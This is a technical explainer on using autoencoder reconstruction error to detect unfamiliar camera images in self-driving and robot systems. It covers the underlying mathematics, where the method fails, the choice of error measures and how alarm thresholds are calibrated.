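# Autoencoder reconstruction error as an out-of-distribution signal for camera images: how it works, when it fails, and averaging over frames

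## What an autoencoder is and how its error became a warning signal

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input to a short code and then rebuilds the input from that code. After training on camera images from ordinary conditions, it rebuilds similar images with small error. A large error on a new image can therefore be a sign that the scene no longer resembles the training images. Engineers use this error to monitor cars and robots that steer by camera, because a steering network does not usually signal when its input is unfamiliar.

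In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss, Calzana and colleagues (2019) ran DAVE-2 in a driving simulator. DAVE-2 is a network from the chipmaker NVIDIA that turns a camera image into a steering angle. In sunshine, which resembled its training conditions, the car drove normally. In light rain it stopped following the centre of the road, and in heavy rain at night it drove off the road. The network kept producing steering angles throughout, with no indication of when they were unreliable. An autoencoder running on the same images had a low error in sunshine, a somewhat higher one in light rain, and one above the alarm threshold in heavy rain at night.

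Newer controllers have the same weakness. *CARE* (2025), a paper on collision avoidance for robots, notes that recent visual navigation models can steer into obstacles when a scene contains unseen objects, or when the camera has a different field of view or mounting. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating nine crashes, one of them fatal, that involved Tesla's camera-only driving system in glare, dust and similar conditions. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's detector for degraded visibility missed the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact in the crashes the agency reviewed. These crashes are evidence that cars need a timely warning, but NHTSA does not describe how the detector works, so they don't help us judge whether an autoencoder would provide one.

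### Encoder, bottleneck and decoder

An autoencoder has two parts, an encoder $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a code $z = f(x)$, and a decoder $g$ that turns the code back into an image $x' = g(z)$ of the original size. The layer that holds the code is called the bottleneck, and its width limits how much information reaches the decoder. A colour image of 66 by 200 pixels, the size that Stocco and colleagues fed to their steering networks, contains 39,600 numbers. If the code has, say, 100 numbers, the encoder has to discard nearly everything, and the decoder has to reconstruct the image from what is left.

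This can work when the images are similar to one another. Pictures of one road in sunshine share the same sky, tarmac and verge. The decoder's weights can store these shared features, leaving the code to hold what varies, such as the position of the next bend. Without a bottleneck or some other restriction, the network could copy its input to its output. It would then rebuild a snowstorm as accurately as a sunny road, and its error would be useless as a warning.

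Training needs no labels, because each image serves as its own target. For $n$ training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the training procedure adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average error

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(x_i,\, g(f(x_i))\big),$$

where $d$ is some measure of the distance between an image and its reconstruction. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, list several options, among them the absolute difference and an index of structural similarity, but the typical choice is the squared difference. For an image of width $W$ and height $H$ with $C$ colour channels, the reconstruction error is the mean squared difference over all the values in the image:

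$$d(x,x') = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i=1}^{W}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big(x_{ijc}-x'_{ijc}\big)^2 .$$

For example, a grey image of two by two pixels has $W = H = 2$ and $C = 1$. Suppose its pixels are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the autoencoder outputs 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The differences are 0, −0.1, 0 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.02, and dividing by four gives an error of 0.005. Now suppose a bright raindrop raises the second pixel to 1.0, but the autoencoder, trained on images without raindrops, outputs the same four values. The second difference is now 0.5, the squares add up to 0.26, and the error is 0.065, thirteen times as large. A colour version would have twelve values, so the sum would be divided by twelve.

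Many monitors use a variant called the variational autoencoder (VAE). For each image, its encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes, usually a mean and a spread for every number in the code. During training, the decoder reconstructs the image from a sample of that distribution. The training objective also includes a penalty that grows as the distribution moves away from a fixed prior, commonly a standard normal distribution. A VAE still produces a reconstruction, so an alarm can use the same pixel error.

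### Unfamiliar images and dangerous ones

A distribution shift is a lasting change in the kind of inputs a system receives, such as when rain sets in, night falls, or someone remounts the camera at a different angle. A single odd frame, such as one showing a flash of sunlight off a windscreen, is too brief to count as a shift. Stocco and colleagues expected such frames to have little effect on the driving but to cause false alarms.

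A harmful failure is different again, because it is a failure of the whole vehicle. Stocco and colleagues count a misbehaviour only when the network's outputs cause the complete system to break one of its requirements, and they studied only collisions and cars leaving the road. They did not grade individual steering angles because nobody knows the best angle for a new scene, and that angle depends on things like speed. Slightly poor angles may also do no harm unless several in a row take the car off the road.

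The reconstruction error measures how much one network's reconstruction of an image differs from the original pixels, so it measures none of these directly. It can stay low in a dangerous situation. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) points out that completely different traffic situations often produce similar images. For example, a scene with a red light and the same scene with a green light differ in only a handful of pixels.

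The error can also be high when nothing is wrong. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and notes in a footnote that wipers and headlights may deal with general rain and darkness. The regulator is concerned with whether conditions have exceeded the system's capability. An autoencoder trained only in dry daylight could give a large error on a wet night that the car handles well.

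Even the narrower claim that an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) goes beyond what the reconstruction error measures. Yoon and colleagues call an input OOD when its probability density under the training distribution is at or below some level $\rho$, and they focus on $\rho = 0$, meaning inputs that the training distribution could not produce. They also stress that the reconstruction error is not a likelihood, so an error ten times the usual size does not mean that the image is ten times less probable.

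### Training on normal images and scoring the alarms

The autoencoder is trained only on nominal data, the normal images that define what counts as familiar. This is partly out of necessity, because unexpected conditions are by definition unknown at training time. Stocco and colleagues also remark that anyone who had examples of such conditions would use them to train a better driving network. The system raises an alarm whenever the reconstruction error exceeds a chosen threshold $\tau$.

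Testing the alarm does require abnormal images. The true positive rate is the share of abnormal images that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of normal images that do. Suppose three normal images have errors of 0.004, 0.006 and 0.010, and two abnormal images have errors of 0.008 and 0.020. A threshold of 0.007 catches both abnormal images, a true positive rate of 100%, but also flags one of the three normal images. Raising the threshold to 0.015 removes the false alarm but misses one of the abnormal images.

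Researchers often want a score that does not depend on the threshold, and the usual one is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it equals the chance that a random abnormal image has a higher error than a random normal one, which makes it easy to calculate by hand for a small set. The five images above form six pairs of one abnormal and one normal image. The abnormal image with error 0.020 beats all three normal ones, and the one with 0.008 beats two of them. That is five wins out of six, an AUROC of about 0.83. (A tie would count as half a win.)

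An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the ranking is reversed because the autoencoder tends to rebuild the abnormal images better than the normal ones. The AUROC applies only to a particular pair of test sets, so the same autoencoder might rank snow scenes almost perfectly but do no better than chance on fog. A high AUROC also doesn't establish where to set the threshold or whether the alarm would come in time to be useful.

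### From a test vehicle to video monitoring

*Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation* (Pomerleau, 1992) described a real vehicle that used a version of the idea, although later papers usually credit work published in 1995. The vehicle's small steering network, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, received road images of 30 by 32 pixels. Pomerleau added a second set of outputs, which rebuilt the input image from the same hidden layer that produced the steering direction. Training took about three minutes, while a person drove a quarter to half a mile. On a separate quarter-mile stretch that began as a one-lane path and became a two-lane street, the reconstruction error rose and fell with the steering error (correlation 0.92). The vehicle slowed down when the reconstruction error was high. The system also ran several networks side by side, each trained for one type of road, and steered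 with whichever rebuilt the current image best.

A correlation of 0.92 is impressive, though it comes from one short drive with one main change of road. Pomerleau's design also differs from most later ones in how it measures error. It uses one minus the correlation between the image and its reconstruction, which is unaffected by differences in overall brightness and contrast between the two. Pomerleau chose this measure because such differences can arise even in familiar scenes. Mean squared error includes them in full.

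The other feature is the hidden layer that steering and reconstruction shared. If this layer could not encode a road properly, both suffered, so the two errors had a common cause. Pomerleau considered giving the reconstruction its own hidden units and left open whether this might weaken the prediction of steering errors. Stocco and colleagues kept their autoencoders entirely separate from the driving network. They count this as an advantage, since the monitor works with any controller and requires no changes to it. However, the error then reflects which images the autoencoder reconstructs poorly, and the controller may have trouble with different ones. *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) restores part of the link by picking out the regions of an image that matter most to the driving network before the autoencoder receives it.

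*A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification* (Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck, 1995) describes Hippo, a system that learned to rebuild examples of only one class and assigned a new example to that class if it could rebuild the example accurately. A 2001 follow-up, *Supervised Versus Unsupervised Binary-Learning by Feedforward Neural Networks*, sums up the results on three real-world problems. The autoencoder was more accurate than a conventional supervised network on two of them and equally accurate on the third. So a network could learn to recognise a class without any examples from outside it, which is useful to someone who has plenty of sunny driving footage but none of the conditions that will cause problems.

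Video monitoring took up the same principle. *Learning Temporal Regularity in Video Sequences* (2016) describes an autoencoder trained on several video datasets, 1 hour and 50 minutes in total. It adds up the pixel errors in each frame to get a frame error $e(t)$ and converts that to a regularity score,

$$s(t) = 1 - \frac{e(t) - \min_t e(t)}{\max_t e(t)},$$

so that the best-rebuilt frame scores 1 and badly rebuilt frames score lower. The minimum and maximum come from the video itself. This suits a search through recorded footage, but a moving car cannot wait for the end of the video to learn the maximum. The formula also gives some frame the lowest score even in a video where nothing unusual happens. A live monitor needs a threshold fixed in advance from nominal data.

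*An overview of deep learning based methods for unsupervised and semi-supervised anomaly detection in videos* (2018) explains that the error can also be kept as a map, with one value per pixel, to show where in the frame the reconstruction went wrong. A 2022 survey of machine learning for driving, *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving*, calls reconstruction error a common way to score OOD inputs. One system it describes reverts to a safe setting when the autoencoder flags an image as novel, and collects new training data there.

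All these detectors assume that an autoencoder rebuilds unfamiliar images worse than familiar ones. The 2001 follow-up to Hippo states this as a rule that a new example belongs to the class if and only if the network generalises to it. The training objective $L$ does not guarantee that unfamiliar images will have a higher error, because it averages the error over the training images only. Training on sunny roads lowers the error on sunny roads but does not directly raise it on rainy ones. The error on rainy roads stays high only if what the network learned from sunny ones fails to carry over, and Yoon and colleagues report that autoencoders often rebuild outliers well.

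## Why a change in the scene raises the pixel error

When rain starts on a road, an autoencoder trained only on sunny images of that road can still reconstruct part of the change, such as a slightly darker sky. The part it cannot reconstruct usually raises the error. For a linear autoencoder, a few lines of algebra give the exact change in error and show why a modest change in brightness can raise it more than an obstacle in the road does.

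### The linear case

An image is a list of $n = WHC$ numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, and its code is a list of $d$ numbers. (From here on, $n$ no longer counts training images.) A linear autoencoder only multiplies these numbers by weights and adds up the results. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the only way for such a network to minimise squared error in training is to project each image onto the $d$ directions along which the training images vary most. Statisticians call this principal component analysis (PCA). A direction here is a pattern of pixel changes, such as the whole image getting brighter, or the sky brightening while the road darkens. Two training runs may end with different weights and codes, but Bouman and Heskes (2025) show in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* that the differences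 cancel out between the encoder and the decoder, so the reconstructions agree.

Let $\mu$ be the average training image and $P$ the projection onto the learned directions. The reconstruction $x'$ and the leftover $r$, called the residual, are

$$x' = \mu + P(x-\mu), \qquad r = x - x'.$$

The residual $r$ is perpendicular to every learned direction. The reconstruction error is the squared length of $r$ divided by the number of values $n$, $E(x) = \|r\|^2/n$.

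Now add a change $s$ to the image. The projection absorbs $Ps$, the part of the change that lies along the learned directions, and leaves $s_\perp = s - Ps$. The new residual is $r + s_\perp$, and squaring it gives

$$E(x+s) = E(x) + \frac{2}{n}\, r\cdot s_\perp + \frac{\|s_\perp\|^2}{n}.$$

So the new error is the old error, plus a cross term, plus $1/n$ times the squared length of the part of the change outside the learned directions.

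Suppose an image has two pixels that were always equally bright in training, so the one learned direction is "both pixels brighten together". The image (0.5, 0.5) then has no error. Adding 0.2 to both pixels stays on the learned direction, so the error remains zero. Adding 0.2 to one pixel and subtracting 0.2 from the other is entirely outside that direction, and the error becomes (0.2² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.04. Adding 0.4 to the first pixel alone is the sum of these two changes. The network reproduces the shared brightening, so the error is again 0.04. *S2S-FDD* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in industrial machinery, gives the squared length of the part outside the learned directions as $\|s_\perp\|^2 = \|s\|^2 \sin^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the change $s$ and the space of learned directions. Changing one pixel alone makes an angle of 45 degrees, so half of the squared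 length lies outside the learned direction.

The cross term can be positive or negative. If every training image undergoes the same change, the cross term averages to zero over those images, because their residuals average to zero. For a single image, its magnitude can be as large as $2\sqrt{E(x)\,\|s_\perp\|^2/n}$. With an old error of 0.004 and a last term of 0.001, for example, the new error could lie between 0.001 and 0.009. Some changes depend on the image in a way that makes the cross term consistently negative. Blur, for instance, removes fine detail that the network was failing to rebuild, so it can lower the error.

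### Noise, brightness and texture

Changes in weather, lighting or sensor can alter how a scene looks without altering what is in it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which covers camera-based aircraft landing, calls these changes covariate shifts. The formula gives very different values for different covariate shifts.

Sensor noise changes every pixel independently. If the noise has variance $v$, its squared length is about $nv$, spread evenly over all $n$ directions. The projection absorbs only the share that falls along the $d$ learned ones, so the error rises by about $v(1 - d/n)$. As an illustration, take a grey image of 160 by 120 pixels, which has 19,200 values, with a code of 100 numbers and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance is 0.0025, and the error rises by about 0.00249. The network absorbs only half a percent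 of the noise, because 100 numbers cannot record 19,200 independent fluctuations. (Noise that was already present in the training images is part of the old error, so only the extra noise counts.)

Noise is also easy to detect in experiments. Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, trained several autoencoders on clean, high-quality images and tested them on degraded ones. On images with added noise, a plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 1.000 and a VAE had 0.998.

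Unlike noise, a uniform brightness offset changes all the pixels by the same amount. An offset of 0.05 has a squared length of $0.0025n$, so on average it adds at most 0.0025 to the error, and it adds that much only if the training images were all about equally bright. If they were taken between dawn and noon, overall brightness is one of the patterns that varied most, so the network will have learned it and the same offset will add almost nothing. A camera's automatic exposure also produces offsets like this from one frame to the next, so the choice of training images affects how much the error fluctuates over time.

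The cross term can matter a good deal for a single image. Suppose the network has not learned brightness, and an image is already 0.02 brighter than its reconstruction on average. The offset then adds 0.0045 to the error, but would add only 0.0005 if the image were 0.02 darker instead.

An unfamiliar texture raises the error to the extent that the learned directions cannot express it. A fine pattern that raises every other pixel by 0.05 and lowers the rest by 0.05 has the same squared length as the brightness offset. A network that has learned only smooth variations reproduces almost none of this pattern, so the error rises by nearly the full 0.0025. A network trained on gravel roads might reproduce some of it.

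How much the pixel error rises depends on both the scene and the network. In the rain tests of Yamaç and colleagues, the plain autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.440, slightly worse than guessing, while the VAE had 0.791 on the same images. The plain autoencoder also reconstructed clean images much more accurately, so it could probably reconstruct the rain streaks too.

### Why small objects barely register

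Suppose an obstacle of 12 by 12 pixels appears in the same 160 by 120 image and differs from the road behind it by 0.5 per pixel, half the distance from black to white. If the network outputs bare road in its place, the obstacle's 144 pixels add 144 × 0.5² = 36 to the sum of squared errors. Dividing by the image's 19,200 pixels gives a mean squared error of about 0.0019. That is less than the 0.0025 from a brightness offset of 0.05 across the whole image, which a driver would hardly notice.

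In general, an object that fills a fraction $f$ of the image and differs by $\delta$ per pixel adds about $f\delta^2$ to the error if the network rebuilds none of it. A camera with more pixels doesn't increase this amount, because the obstacle and the image gain pixels in the same proportion. At half the distance, however, the obstacle measures 24 by 24 pixels and adds 0.0075, four times as much. The error is therefore smallest when there is still plenty of room to brake.

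The increase in error from the obstacle also has to stand out against ordinary variation in the old error $E(x)$. *ARES* (2022), a method for scoring anomalies, builds on the observation that normal error differs between kinds of input. A tree-lined road has more detail for the autoencoder to reconstruct than an empty motorway, so its error is usually higher. If normal frames have errors between 0.003 and 0.006, an obstacle that adds 0.0019 to a frame with an error of 0.003 raises it to 0.0049, which is still well inside the normal range.

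Averaging the error over all pixels therefore works well for detecting changes that cover the whole image, such as heavy noise or snow on the ground, but it gives too little weight to small objects. This makes the average unreliable for warning about a child or a fallen box.

### From flat to curved surfaces

Practical autoencoders have nonlinear layers, so the learned range (the set of images the network can output) is a curved surface. This is useful because ordinary scenes do not form a flat set. Averaging a picture of a car on the left with a picture of the same car on the right gives a double exposure, with no car in the middle. A linear network that can output both pictures can also output the double exposure, but a nonlinear one can in principle avoid it.

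A smooth surface is nearly flat close to any one image, so the formula still holds approximately for small changes, with the directions along the surface in place of the learned ones. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) describes a high error as a sign that an input lies off the surface, provided the network has learned the surface accurately. But this idealises the network as a projection.

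A projection leaves unchanged anything already on its surface, so applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once. *Encoder-Decoder Manifold Alignment for Idempotent Generation* (2026) proves that if a second pass through a network changes the result for even one image, the network is not a projection onto any surface. Standard autoencoders generally lack this property, according to *Context-dependent manifold learning* (2026). To have it, a network must recover the original code when it encodes a decoded image. Ordinary training does not enforce this, but *Learning Nonlinear Projections for Reduced-Order Modeling of Dynamical Systems using Constrained Autoencoders* (2023) shows how to build layers that do.

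Even a network that passes may not output the nearest point on its surface. For the earlier two-pixel images in which both pixels are equal, the encoder could copy the first pixel and the decoder could output that value twice. This network would rebuild every training image perfectly. Given (0.5, 0.9), it would output (0.5, 0.5), an error of 0.08. The nearest point with equal pixels is (0.7, 0.7), which would give an error of 0.04. Yamaç and colleagues state the general rule that an image's distance from the learned range is never more than its reconstruction error, and that the two are equal only when the output is a nearest point. A large error therefore does not prove that an image is far from what the network can output.

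Both encoders in this example have zero error on the training images, so training does not favour the better one. Šmídl, Bím and Pevný (2019) note in *Anomaly scores for generative models* that reconstruction error still gives good results in many experiments, even without a guarantee for images unlike the training data.

### Other ways to measure the difference

Squaring gives large differences extra weight, since doubling a difference quadruples its contribution. The mean absolute error doesn't, so it is less sensitive to a few extreme pixels but even worse at detecting small objects. The obstacle's mean absolute difference over the whole image is 0.00375, compared with 0.05 for the brightness offset.

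A more promising option is to score regions of the image instead of averaging over all of it. *An Encoder-Decoder Based Approach for Anomaly Detection with Application in Additive Manufacturing* (2019) searches the error map for the window with the largest sum of squares and uses that sum as the score. For a 12 by 12 window that fits the obstacle exactly, the mean squared error is 0.25. A simpler method is to cut the image into fixed tiles and score each one separately, as *Unsupervised anomaly detection in MeV ultrafast electron diffraction* (2025) does with images from a physics instrument. With tiles of 40 by 40 pixels, a tile that contains the whole obstacle has an error of 0.0225. If the obstacle is split evenly among four tiles, each has an error of 0.0056.

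The table compares these scores for the same illustrative obstacle and brightness offset, assuming that the network rebuilds neither.

| Score | Brightness offset of 0.05 | 12 by 12 obstacle | Obstacle relative to offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.05 | 0.00375 | 0.075 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0025 | 0.0019 | 0.75 |
| Largest squared error in a 40 by 40 tile | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | 9 |
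| Largest squared error in a 12 by 12 window | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 100 |

The smallest window also picks up the network's ordinary mistakes. A 12 by 12 window has 16,241 possible positions in this image, and the score is the highest error among them. The mistakes are usually at edges. If the reconstruction shifts a kerb with a contrast of 0.5 sideways by one pixel, a window along the kerb has an error of 0.021 although nothing is abnormal. The obstacle in this example has a far higher error, but an obstacle closer to the colour of the road would be hard to distinguish from the shifted kerb.

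Meissen, Wiestler and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score*, measured how much such mistakes can hide an anomaly. They took brain scans of healthy adults, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and painted a disc with a radius of 20 pixels onto each. They used a blurred copy of the healthy scan as the reconstruction, to imitate an autoencoder that removes the disc but reconstructs imperfectly. They then checked how well the map of absolute errors picked out the disc. Even with slight blurring, performance dropped sharply for discs with values between about 0.2 and 0.6, the range of ordinary brain tissue. The drop was similar when they replaced the blurred copies with trained autoencoders' reconstructions of the healthy scans.

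Texture made little difference in Meissen and colleagues' tests. Randomly shuffling the pixels inside the disc destroys all the anatomy there, but the result was about as hard to detect as a disc of uniform average grey. Pixel error depends on how large the differences are, not how they are arranged. The images were greyscale, and Meissen and colleagues suspect the problem is less severe in colour.

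The structural similarity index (SSIM) takes the arrangement into account. It compares a small patch $p$ of the image with the matching patch $q$ of the reconstruction:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(p,q) = \frac{(2\mu_p\mu_q + c_1)(2\sigma_{pq} + c_2)}{(\mu_p^2+\mu_q^2+c_1)(\sigma_p^2+\sigma_q^2+c_2)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\sigma_{pq}$ is the covariance, which measures whether the two patches get brighter and darker in the same places. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, typically 0.01 and 0.03, prevent division by numbers near zero. Identical patches score 1.

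Suppose an image patch has a mean brightness of 0.5. If the reconstruction is the same patch but 0.05 brighter, the squared error is 0.0025 per pixel and SSIM is 0.996. If the patch has a fine texture with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the reconstruction is flat grey with the same mean brightness, the squared error is again 0.0025 per pixel, but SSIM is 0.923. The missing texture therefore moves SSIM about seventeen times as far from 1 as the brightness offset does.

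Bergmann, Löwe and colleagues (2018) tested this on factory inspection in *Improving Unsupervised Defect Segmentation by Applying Structural Similarity to Autoencoders*. Their autoencoders removed defects from the reconstruction, but the squared-error map often failed to reveal them because the replacement had grey values similar to the defect's. On images of nanofibre material, training and scoring with SSIM raised the per-pixel AUROC from 0.688 to 0.966. Using a VAE with a pixel-by-pixel score did not help. Close-up images of a repeating material are much more uniform than road scenes, so a driving monitor might gain less from SSIM.

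Squared error is also biased towards inputs with small values. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) shows that the upper limit on the error is roughly proportional to the overall magnitude of the input's values. A dark image can therefore have a low error partly because it is dark. Zhou corrects for this with a normalised distance, but applies it to features from an image classifier rather than to pixels.

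### Practical strengths

Despite these weaknesses, reconstruction error is easy to use. It requires only normal images for training, and a few can be enough. Bergmann and colleagues trained on patches from five defect-free images of the nanofibre material. Zhou argues that abnormal images would be of limited use anyway, because no collection can cover all the ways an image might be unfamiliar, and a detector trained on a few abnormal examples tends to generalise poorly.

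The monitor can be separate from the controller, so engineers don't have to retrain it when the steering network changes, as long as the camera and the normal conditions stay the same.

Small images take little time to process. Bergmann and colleagues measured 2.23 milliseconds for one pass through their network on a V100, a data-centre graphics chip, with patches of 128 by 128 pixels. A camera running at 30 frames per second allows about 33 milliseconds per frame. Larger images can take much longer if the monitor processes them in overlapping patches. A full nanofibre image of 1024 by 700 pixels took 3.61 seconds. A car's computer is also likely to have less spare capacity than a data-centre chip.

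The error map takes no extra computation, since the same subtraction produces it. After an alarm, an engineer can use it to tell a smear on the lens from something on the road.

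## Turning the error into an alarm threshold

To turn the reconstruction error of a single video frame, its frame score, into a warning, an engineer must choose a threshold $\tau$. The engineer usually starts with a tolerable false alarm rate $\alpha$, such as 1% of normal frames, and sets $\tau$ to the error that this share of normal frames would exceed. This requires only normal images, but the choice of images matters.

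### Calibration data

Calibration data, the nominal images used to set the threshold, must not include images the autoencoder trained on. Training lowers the error more on those images than on new ones, so a threshold based on training errors will usually be too low, and ordinary new frames will exceed it too often. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Autoencoders for Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) still puts the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training errors, and Stocco and colleagues also derived theirs from training images.

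Holding back random frames from the same drives doesn't solve the problem, because at 10 frames a second most of them have a near copy in the training set, taken a tenth of a second earlier or later. *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026) measured the effect on a network that separates an image into surface colour and lighting. With a random split of frames, the surface colour scored 17.65 decibels, where higher is better. Training on the earlier part of each scene and testing on the later part gave 17.28, and testing on entirely new scenes gave 16.16. The drop from 17.65 to 16.16 means roughly 40% more squared error. This network is not an autoencoder, so the figure may not carry over, but near copies should lower an autoencoder's error on held-back frames for the same reason. Calibration images should therefore come from separate routes or days.

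Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, obtained calibration data in both ways. For a simulated emergency braking system, they trained a VAE on 8,160 images and ran more simulations to get 2,040 calibration images. For a steering network, they randomly split 633 images into 506 for training and 127 for calibration, so some calibration images were probably near copies of training images.

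A threshold set on separate validation data can still give the wrong false alarm rate. *Training Strategies for Autoencoder-based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks* (2020), which deals with power grids, set the threshold at the 99th percentile of validation errors, aiming for a false alarm rate of 1%. The rate on normal test data was 3.01%.

### An empirical quantile

The simplest procedure reads the threshold directly off the calibration errors:

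1. Run the trained autoencoder on $m$ calibration frames and record their errors.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Calculate the rank $k = \lceil (m+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the $k$-th smallest error as $\tau$, and raise an alarm for any frame with a larger error.

With 99 calibration errors and a rate of 5%, $k$ is 95. At 1%, $k$ is 99, so the threshold is the largest error in the set. At 0.5%, $k$ is 100, but there is no hundredth error. *ENCP* (2026), which applies this rule to robots that navigate by verbal instructions, makes the threshold infinite in that case. A monitor with an infinite threshold would never raise an alarm. A finite threshold requires at least 99 calibration errors for a rate of 1%, and at least 999 for 0.1%.

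This procedure makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed, but a strict threshold depends on very few frames. If one of the 99 frames happened to show the sun reflecting off a wet road, that frame alone would set the 1% threshold.

### A fitted gamma distribution

Fitting a smooth curve makes use of all the errors instead of the few highest. Stocco and colleagues do this in their monitoring tool, SelfOracle. Their argument starts with the individual pixels. Suppose that the difference between each pixel and its reconstruction follows a normal distribution centred on zero, with a spread that may vary from pixel to pixel. If the differences are independent and have equal variances, the average of their squares, which is the reconstruction error, follows a gamma distribution exactly. If the variances differ, a gamma distribution is usually a reasonable approximation. It covers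 only positive numbers and has a longer tail on the right, with density

$$f(e) = \frac{b^a}{\Gamma(a)}\, e^{a-1} \exp(-b e),$$

where $e$ is the reconstruction error, $a$ is the shape, $b$ is the rate, and $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The mean is $a/b$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{a}/b$.

To set a threshold, the engineer collects the nominal errors and finds the shape $a$ and rate $b$ that make them most probable. The best rate is $a$ divided by the mean error, but the shape has no closed formula, so a computer finds it by successive approximation. The threshold is then $\tau = F^{-1}(1-\alpha)$, where $F(e)$ is the probability of an error of at most $e$ under the fitted distribution.

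In the example published with SelfOracle, the gamma distribution fitted to a VAE's errors has a shape of 15 and a second parameter, $\beta$, of 392. If $\beta$ is the rate, the mean error is 15/392, or about 0.038, and the standard deviation is about 0.010. The threshold is then about 0.056 for a false alarm rate of 5% and about 0.065 for 1%.

The paper defines $\beta$ inconsistently. Its density formula treats $\beta$ as a rate, but its fitting formula, the mean error divided by the shape, gives a scale, which is one divided by the rate. Taking 392 as a scale would make the mean error 5,880, which is impossible for pixels between 0 and 1. Anyone reusing the numbers should check which convention their software follows, because entering 392 as a scale would make the threshold about 154,000 times too high and the alarm would never go off.

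The fitted shape of 15 is also far below the value implied by the pixel argument. A sum of $j$ independent squared errors with equal variances has a shape of $j/2$. A 66 by 200 colour image has 39,600 values, so the shape would be 19,800 and the standard deviation of the frame scores would be less than 1% of their mean. With a shape of 15, it is 26% of the mean, the same as for only 30 independent errors. Pixel errors evidently rise and fall together, probably because some frames are harder to rebuild than others. The gamma distribution may still fit well, but the evidence has to come from the observed errors.

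On simulated laps in normal conditions, SelfOracle's VAE had a false alarm rate of 4.6% at the 5% setting and 0.2% at the 1% setting. This is only a rough check, because the rates are for groups of 30 frames and SelfOracle had already smoothed the errors over time.

Even if the distribution fits the calibration data well, the threshold can be wrong when that data is unrepresentative. Suppose normal frames on a new route have errors 40% higher than the calibration frames, about the gap that *The frame-level leakage trap* found between random frames and new scenes. With the gamma distribution above, the 1% threshold of 0.065 would then flag about 20% of the normal frames.

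### Conformal p-values

The conformal p-value of a new frame is roughly the share of calibration scores that are at least as large as its own score. For calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ and a new score $s$, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, define it as

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{m+1},$$

where # means "the number of". The monitor raises an alarm if $p \le \alpha$.

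For example, suppose the nine calibration errors are 0.024, 0.028, 0.031, 0.034, 0.037, 0.041, 0.045, 0.052 and 0.060. A new frame with an error of 0.050 has two calibration errors above it, so its p-value is 3/10. A frame with an error of 0.2 has none above it, so its p-value is 1/10. That is the lowest possible with nine calibration errors, so a monitor set to a false-alarm rate of 5% could never raise an alarm.

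For the same $\alpha$, the p-value and the empirical quantile flag the same frames, but the p-value also shows how unusual each frame is.

Cai and Koutsoukos leave out the two added ones and divide the count by $m$. A frame that scores above all 127 of their calibration images then has a p-value of zero, which sets off an alarm however low the chosen false-alarm rate is. About one normal frame in 128 would score this high by chance. The added ones keep the p-value above zero.

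With this p-value, a normal frame sets off the alarm with probability at most $\alpha$ if the calibration scores and the new score are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new score is then equally likely to have any of the $m+1$ ranks, so its chance of being among the highest fraction $\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. This holds for any fixed scoring method, however poor, that was not trained on the calibration images.

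Video frames are not exchangeable, since each one resembles the frame before it. One solution is to treat a whole drive as a single observation and use its highest score, as *ENCP* does for each navigation episode. This works however similar the frames within a drive are, as long as the drives are exchangeable. But a false alarm rate of 1% then requires at least 99 calibration drives, and the rate applies to drives instead of frames.

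Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, gave each run of a two-armed robot that plugs in cables a single score, and had only seven normal runs for setting each threshold. They aimed to pass 85% of normal runs, but with an autoencoder's reconstruction error as the score, an average of 80.6% passed, and the share varied widely between random splits of the data. They attribute such mismatches to the small number of runs.

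Even with exchangeable data, the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets an engineer might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that someone with an "unlucky" set can get too many false alarms from then on. Suppose the threshold is the largest of 99 independent scores, for an intended false-alarm rate of 1%. The true rate will exceed 2% if all 99 scores miss the top 2% of normal scores, which has a probability of $0.98^{99}$, or about 14%. Bates and colleagues offer a correction that makes such an excess rare, but it also means detecting fewer anomalies.

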